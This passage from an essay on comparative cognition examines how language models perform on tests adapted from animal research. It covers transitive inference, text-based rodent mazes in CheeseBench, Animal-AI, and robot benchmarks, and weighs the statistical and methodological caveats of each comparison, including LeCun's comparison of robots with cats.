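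The copy of *Position* that went to peer reviewers gives these average results:

| Task | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A against C, or B against D | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Animals in true order | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Random strings | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Animals in reverse order | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Trial-by-trial task with new pairs | 0.40 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o learned the practice pairs within three to five trials each and kept getting them right, but it scored at about chance on the new pairs. Rane and colleagues concluded that it had no general ability to make transitive inferences.

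The last figure is uncertain because the methods section doesn't give the number of test questions. If the model got 4 out of 10 right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent; if it got 40 out of 100 right, the range would be 30 to 50 per cent. The copy also mentions test pairs up to six places apart, although pairs that exclude A and G can be at most four apart. Still, a score near one half after almost perfect scores in practice suggests that the model learned the pairs without combining them into an order.

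### What the failure means

In the trial-by-trial task, the learner isn't told that the items have an order. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, point out that the results for neighbouring pairs don't determine the results for the other pairs. For example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. In their view, a learner's choices on the other pairs show its inclinations and don't by themselves measure its ability. GPT-4o might have passed if the prompt had mentioned a hidden ranking.

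Animals may also pass without reasoning. If a pigeon values a word or picture a little more each time choosing it brings food, and a little less each time it doesn't, the right sequence of training can put the values in the correct order. The pigeon then only has to choose the item with the higher value. Allen (2006) describes a long dispute between such associative explanations and more cognitive ones. Each may be right for some birds. In a study described in Drake University's *relational learning*, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, impaired only the pigeons that weren't relying on such values.

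Geerts and colleagues found a similar split in small neural networks. They trained one network on neighbouring pairs from a single fixed order of seven images. It learned the order in its weights and could judge pairs it had never seen. Another network got a new order in every prompt, along with the answers for neighbouring pairs. It learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy the answer, so it failed on new pairs unless they included an item from one end. Like the second network, GPT-4o had to learn the words from the conversation, because its weights were frozen. Copying could therefore explain its results, though nobody has looked inside GPT-4o to check.

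A third small network was trained only to fit straight lines to examples in its prompt, never on orderings, but it did infer the missing comparisons. Geerts and colleagues also tested two hints on seven commercial or openly available LLMs. For all but the smallest model, "Imagine all of these items lie on a number line" helped more than the same hint with a circle.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial-by-trial task on a newer model. The closest study, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), tested 22 open models with up to 70 billion weights. Many of these models are newer than GPT-4o, but all are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Russin and colleagues used the pattern of errors to distinguish between two ways of solving the problem.

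People and many animals compare two items in an ordered series more easily when the items are far apart. This would happen if they had placed the items along a mental line, where neighbours are easy to confuse. Step-by-step reasoning should instead make distant items harder to compare, because it would take more steps and allow more mistakes. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found items arranged along such a line inside small networks and in a pretrained LLM's representations of sizes and digits.

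Russin and colleagues found both patterns in LLMs. When they asked about facts the models already knew, such as which of two countries has more people, greater distance made the question easier. When the prompt gave a made-up order of people's heights, greater distance made the question harder. This reversal appeared in 15 of 18 models. Forty human volunteers, tested with pictures, showed the same two patterns. Russin and colleagues know of no animal that has shown the second pattern.

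GPT-4o doesn't fully fit this pattern. In the experiment by Rane and colleagues, greater distance made questions easier for GPT-4o even with random strings, which it can't have learned beforehand. The prompts and models differed, so the reason is unclear.

The new study changes how to read GPT-4o's score of 0.78 on the reversed animals. Russin and colleagues gave 99 people statements such as "The horse is heavier than the dog". For half of the group the statements were true, and for the rest they followed a shuffled order. People given the shuffled statements were less accurate too. If this drop showed that a model can't make transitive inferences, it would show the same about people, so treating it as a special defect of the model would be anthropofabulation. Letting LLMs write out their reasoning first also largely restored their accuracy, raising it on reversed orders in 98 of 110 combinations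 of model and subject.

### How a model differs from an animal

Rane and colleagues argue that these methods already work for creatures as different as wasps and apes, in reply to the view that LLMs are too unlike any animal for the methods to be worthwhile. That is a good reply about controls, since the logic of Pfungst's test doesn't depend on the subject being a horse. But three differences between LLMs and animals affect how researchers should apply the methods.

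Unlike a pigeon, a language model has probably been trained on descriptions of the classic psychology experiments and their results, so its success on a famous task may be due to contamination. Researchers can keep a task's structure and change everything else, but the model might still recognise the structure.

Models are also much easier to experiment on than animals. An animal remembers its last trial, gets tired and may lose interest in food. A tester can start a model afresh and change one word of the prompt. However, a thousand runs of one model still test only one subject, so they are weak evidence about other models. Researchers can also alter a network and then restore it, which gives evidence about mechanism that is very hard to get from an animal. Russin and colleagues used this method on an LLM called Qwen3-32B. Removing the information about rank from its internal numbers reduced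 its accuracy on familiar facts, but not on problems it reasoned through. Switching off 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier in the text, had roughly the reverse effect.

Finally, models use language, so a tester can explain the task to them. This saves weeks of training and removes one common cause of false negatives. But a model's explanation of how it solved a problem is poor evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the one, which didn't match its actual method. GPT-4o could define transitive inference well and still fail the version given to pigeons.

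### Morgan's canon without a ladder

Morgan's canon assumes a scale of lower and higher faculties. For animals, evolution and childhood give some idea of the order. Learning by habit occurs in a wide range of species and early in life, whereas explicit reasoning is rarer and comes later. Language models have no evolutionary history or childhood to suggest an order. When a model adds two numbers, it may recall the answer or use a general method, and it isn't obvious which counts as lower.

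Rane and colleagues replace "lower" with "simpler", but which explanation is simpler depends on what one measures. Memorising a few answers is simple for a pigeon. For a network that has to handle millions of sums, a general method can take up far less capacity than a list of answers, and then the explanation that credits the network with more ability is also the simpler one. De Waal argues that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that they have similar motives. This argument doesn't extend to a language model, because it isn't related to us in that way.

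The objection is sound when someone uses Morgan's canon to conclude that a model "merely" predicts text, because ranking explanations in advance can't settle what a model does. It matters less in experiments, where researchers can compare explanations without ranking them. "The horse calculates" and "the horse watches the questioner" predict different results when the questioner doesn't know the answer, so Pfungst could find out which was right by testing the horse with such questioners. Morgan later added that his canon doesn't rule out a higher faculty when there is independent evidence for it. Researchers can get such evidence about a model by altering its internal states.

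Researchers still have to decide what to assume before they have evidence, and the harm a mistake could do is a better guide than a scale of mental faculties. A hospital should assume that a model can't handle unfamiliar cases until somebody shows that it can. A laboratory checking whether a model could break into computer networks should assume that it could, because a false negative would be the more dangerous error.

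### A checklist for claims about a model's abilities

These questions apply to claims that a model has an ability and, with small changes, to claims that it lacks one.

1. Which system did the testers use? The answer should include the model's version, its harness and the date.
2. Is the claim about what the model does or how it does it? "It answers questions about beliefs correctly" needs less evidence than "it represents what other people believe".
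3. How else could it have got that score? A good study names at least one rival explanation and includes a condition in which the two predict different results.
4. Could the prompt or the person marking the answers have given it help?
5. Does it still succeed with new items, new wording and material written after its training ended?
6. What do its mistakes have in common?
7. If it failed, did it know what the task was, receive the information in a usable form and have room to reason?
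8. How did people do on the same test, under the same conditions? Actual scores are needed here, not an assumption that people would get everything right.
9. What result would have changed the claimant's mind? Gilestro asks for an answer that someone could test, that would count equally for a person or an animal, and that the claimant gave before seeing the results.

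## Language models in tests designed for animals

In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) turned nine standard experiments on rats and mice into text and gave them to 13 language models. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7 per cent, compared with an estimated 78.9 per cent for the animals. Bugaud based that estimate on published experiments, none of which used the text version.

### Nine rodent tasks drawn as text

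| Task | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a platform hidden under the water | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one hole that leads to safety | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal arm by the correct path | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the correct arm | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Visit the four baited arms out of eight without repeating one | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | After a pause, pick the option that differs from the one just shown | 80% |
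| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever for food | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Change compartments when a signal warns of a shock | 70% |
| Place preference | Spend more time in the chamber that brought rewards | 75% |

Bugaud drew each apparatus as a grid of characters, with an arrow showing the agent's position and direction. The model could go forward, turn left, turn right or stay, and it chose up to eight actions at a time. It then received the new grid and any reward. It could see its last five exchanges and keep up to 500 characters of notes.

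The prompt was the same for all nine tasks and didn't describe the apparatus or the goal. Only the rewards indicated whether the model was doing the right thing. But the prompt gave the model guidance that nobody can give a rat. It told the model that its only aim was to maximise reward, and advised it to repeat whatever brought rewards, track its position and test hypotheses.

| Agent | Average over nine tasks | Radial arm maze |
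|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 38.0% | not given |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% | 10% |
| Rodent reference | 78.9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% | 100% |

The radial arm maze requires an agent to remember, for 20 steps or more, where it has been. Nearly all the open-weight models, which anyone can download, failed it. Opus 4.7 succeeded every time and Opus 4.6 nine times in ten, with the same prompt and space for notes. So the weaker models' failure doesn't reflect a limit on language models in general.

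The stronger models did worse in the shuttle box. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 95 per cent, while most of the leading commercial models scored between 10 and 40 per cent. Bugaud suggests the commercial models were slow to act at first and learned the signal too late, but he didn't test this. A simple program that records which action worked in each situation scored 100 per cent, so the task doesn't require much intelligence.

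### Why this doesn't make a model smarter than a rat

Bugaud derived the rodent success rates from learning curves in experiments that often measured something else, such as the length of an animal's swim. He calls the results order-of-magnitude reference points. Seven of the nine figures are for mice. The shuttle-box figure comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while sedentary rats in the same study succeeded about 53 per cent of the time. Using the sedentary rats would lower that figure by 17 points, so an eight-point difference between Opus 4.7 and the rodent average means little.

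The rodents also had between 4 and 30 training sessions, whereas the models started with no practice on these versions of the tasks. This difference favours the rodents, but other features of the comparison favour the models.

Each model attempted every task in three views: a map from above, a close-up around the agent, and a rough first-person scene made of text characters. The headline average counts only the best view for each task, which raises the score even if the views are equally difficult. For example, a model with a 70 per cent chance of success in every view, given ten trials in each, would average about 82 per cent on its best view. Bugaud reports that counting only the map lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 per cent, close to the rodents.

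Ten trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. Bugaud uses Wilson intervals, which include every true success rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result. For ten successes in ten trials, the lower limit is where

1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p = 10 / (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 0.72

The 95 per cent interval for the perfect score in the radial arm maze therefore runs from about 72 to 100 per cent, and its lower end is just above the rodents' 70 per cent. But this calculation ignores the fact that the perfect score was the best of three views. A model with a true success rate of 70 per cent would get ten out of ten about 3 per cent of the time in one view, and about 8 per cent of the time in at least one of three. If we treat the 90 trials behind Opus 4.7's overall average as one sample, the interval runs from about 78 to 92 per cent,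 which includes the rodents' overall average.

A rat in the Morris water maze can't see the platform, so it has to find it by swimming around and then remember its position relative to landmarks. Bugaud's map, however, marks the platform with a symbol. A route-finding program that simply heads for any visible goal marker scored 100 per cent. The star maze also shows the goal, so success in either maze may partly reflect map reading.

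Scores also varied with the interface. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57 per cent when it was given only one past exchange, 27 per cent when it was given ten, and 20 per cent when it had to choose 16 actions at a time. Some of this variation must be noise, because three of these comparisons apparently include the same standard settings, yet the model scored 31, 46 and 47 per cent under them. Bugaud says the results describe a model together with its interface.

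The experiment shows that in a small text world, recent models can work out by trial and error what brings rewards and can keep track of where they have been. Comparing them with rats would require giving both equivalent problems and the same criterion for passing.

### Physical reasoning in a simulated arena

A text maze leaves out the animal's body and nearly everything it perceives. Animal-AI restores some of this with a simulated three-dimensional arena, where an agent moves around to collect green and yellow balls and avoid dangerous areas. Its designers adapted the tests from ones used in animal laboratories. The easiest level requires only reaching a ball. Later levels test whether the agent looks for a ball that has gone out of sight, or uses an object as a tool.

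Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave 40 of these tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared the models with 59 children aged 6 to 10 and with the ten best programs from a 2019 competition. The models solved some of the simplest tasks but few of the harder ones. The children did better at every level, and no model beat the competition programs at any level.

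These results are out of date, since all three models are several generations old. The set-up also put the models at a disadvantage. A model wrote a short script, such as "turn 180 degrees", and received one picture after the movement ended, so it could turn past a ball without seeing it. It could write at most 30 scripts per task. The children could steer continuously and learn from one task to the next. Some of the models' failures may therefore have come from difficulty steering, although this is less likely to explain failures on tasks that need only a few well-chosen moves.

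Mecattaf and colleagues tested no animals, and the arena allows a comparison only if someone runs matching experiments on animals. Their results are therefore more informative about how 2024 models differ from schoolchildren than about any other species.

### Language models with robot bodies

More recently, researchers have used language models to control robots. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), models directed a small wheeled robot to find a package of butter and deliver it to someone. The robot's own software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while three people using the same controls averaged 95 per cent. In one task, the recipient had left the place marked on the map, and the robot was supposed to notice this and ask where the person had gone. Every model failed this task in all five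 runs.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported tests of newer models for Anthropic. When models controlled a simulated robot arm directly, they completed 0 to 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When they steered a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk, the best model scored 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks. No model could steer a real robot through one loop of an office corridor. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door.

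A cursor that identified the object at a chosen point and gave its distance raised Claude Mythos Preview's success with the arm from 6 to 32 per cent on a set of ten tasks. This suggests that the model could often plan the task but couldn't judge positions accurately enough from the picture. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

These results fit Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was much easier to make computers match adults at board games and intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has refined animals' sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and that these skills feel effortless because they happen largely outside awareness. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent, so people find it hard even when the underlying calculation is simple.

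Another possible explanation is a shortage of data. People have written down a great deal of mathematics but very little about how to move each finger when picking up a plate. If data is the obstacle, robots should improve quickly once companies record enough movement. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure reported results that support this. Its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports a success rate of 9 per cent for a model that had the same task training but no earlier training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

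These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that they haven't gone through independent peer review. Robots do much better at narrower jobs. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) describes another company's robot, which folded laundry with a 99.1% success rate. The company says the skills the robot is still learning, such as vacuuming and making coffee, aren't reliable enough yet.

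One demonstration resembles biologists' tests of tool use in animals. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (LiYuan, 2026) describes a robot that researchers taught to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana sideways against the table and used it to sweep. This is a promising sign that the robot had learned more than the movements for one brush. A careful animal experiment would also offer an unsuitable object, such as a piece of string, to see whether the animal picks the one that works.

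### Cats, eight-year-olds and learner drivers

Yann LeCun's comparison with cats concerns the slow progress of robots. He made it in February 2026, nine months before his reply to Elon Musk. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes him as saying, "We still don't have a robot that can do what a cat can do." He meant basic physical understanding and control rather than high-level reasoning.

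In his November post, he also addressed the speed of learning, contrasting a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the billions of hours of data behind driverless cars. He held the cars to level 5, which means driving without human help in all conditions. He also wrote that an eight-year-old can outdo any robot "with no prior training".

The reply that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training is correct, but it explains only part of the gap. Seventeen years contain at most about 100,000 waking hours. LeCun spoke of billions of hours of driving data, and even one billion is 10,000 times as much.

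An eight-year-old has also been trained on a lot of data, as LeCun's own figures show. In February he said all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the visual information a child receives in four years. By that estimate, an eight-year-old has received twice that amount through her eyes. LeCun's point was that text is a poor substitute for this experience, so his argument works better as a claim about the kind of experience a learner needs than as a claim that children learn from very little.

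Evolution also prepares people and cats to learn, but it can't have stored much detailed experience in their genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each is 750 million bytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's figure for four years of vision. Genes can still build good eyes, useful reflexes and a brain that learns quickly. François Chollet's definition of intelligence counts such advantages as priors, so a cat that inherits its balance gets less credit for balancing than a robot that has to learn it.

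NDTV quotes another reader who objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and called them superhuman, but who gave none of the accident figures needed to support that word. The objection does reveal an unequal standard, though. Level 5 requires a car to cope in all conditions, while a teenager can pass a driving test without ever having driven on ice. It would be fairer to compare a new driver with a car that is allowed to drive itself only in certain areas or weather.

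A car's failure is also weak evidence about language models, because the companies could have built the car's software differently. LeCun does claim directly that LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) offers a small counterexample. GPT-5.1 steered a wheeled robot towards a toy penguin, using still pictures from the robot's camera. After the robot drove forward and the penguin disappeared from view, the model inferred that the toy was now off to the left and turned that way. The robot touched the penguin in four of five runs. But when the task was to knock it over, only two of five runs fully succeeded, and in one earlier run the model lost track of its target and steered towards a different penguin.

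LeCun's company is building "world models", which learn from cameras and other sensors to predict what will happen next. He was milder about language models in June, when he said that better ones could be one path to superintelligence, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

To test LeCun's driving claim, experimenters could take a robot that has had any amount of other training but has never driven, give it 20 hours with an instructor, and then have it take an ordinary driving test on unfamiliar roads. If it passed, LeCun could no longer say that only people learn to drive so quickly. To find out what helped, they could repeat the test with one robot trained mainly on text and another trained mainly on video and movement. To test his comparison with cats, they could put cats and robots in the same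 unfamiliar room, with food on a high shelf and several ways up, and count the attempts each needed.

### A ladder or a profile

LeCun rejects the idea that human intelligence is general, and calls people "extremely specialised". Yet his remark about cats relies on the idea that intelligence is a ladder, with cats on a low rung that a superintelligence should have passed long ago.

Many researchers of animal minds also reject the ladder. Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, trace it to the *scala naturae*, an old ranking of living things with humans near the top. They note that biologists sometimes call crows "feathered apes", but never ask whether people are "wingless crows, limbed dolphins or bony octopuses". In their view, sensing and moving are part of an animal's cognition. A test designed to exclude them, such as a text maze, may therefore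 exclude part of the ability it is meant to measure.

*More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises a review of 40 years of research, which found that chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows each do very well in one area and poorly in others that researchers had expected to be linked to it. The review also lists areas where some animals outperform people, including navigation and waiting for a larger reward. Other researchers still argue that species differ in a general intelligence made up of related skills. Even if they are right about animals, a language model that has one of these skills may not have the others.

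A profile lists results separately, so it does not require this assumption. A dash in the table means that no study described so far provides a comparable measurement.

| Ability | Language model | Rat or mouse | Parrot | Octopus | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering which arms of a maze it has visited | 100% in text (Opus 4.7) | About 70% | — | — | — |
| Moving in time to avoid a shock or penalty | 10–40% in text for most leading models | About 70% | — | — | — |
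| Saying what is the same or different about new objects | — | — | 79 of 96 (Alex) | — | — |
| Handling objects to reach a goal | At most 5.5% with direct control of an arm | — | — | Seven of seven solved the container puzzle | — |
| Learning games without instructions | 62.7% (Astra, basic harness) | — | — | — | About 48% on easier games |
| Running errands with a wheeled robot | 40% (best model, 2025) | — | — | — | 95% |
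| Keeping what it learned on earlier days | Through saved notes | Improves over several sessions | Alex used his labels for years | — | Yes |

Twenty of the table's 35 cells are empty, and figures in the same row often come from different versions of a task. Some gaps reflect what researchers chose to study. For example, people could say what is different about two objects, but Irene Pepperberg designed that test for a parrot.

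Unless we decide which abilities matter more, we can rank one subject above another only if it scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. Models and rodents don't meet this condition, since a leading model may do better than a rodent in the maze and worse in the shuttle box. Suppose a model scores 100 per cent in the maze and 40 per cent in the shuttle box, and a rodent scores 70 per cent on both. The model ranks higher only if the maze counts for more than half of the total. The ranking therefore depends on how the tests are weighted, and no fact about rats or models determines what the weights should be.

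The easiest missing result to obtain is a human score on CheeseBench. Volunteers could take the nine text tasks with the same prompt, the same limit on notes and ten trials in each view. If most of them scored close to 100 per cent, Opus 4.7's 86.7 per cent would look much less impressive. If they struggled to learn anything from a grid of symbols, the text format would probably be harder than the rodents' real apparatus, and the model's score would be more surprising.
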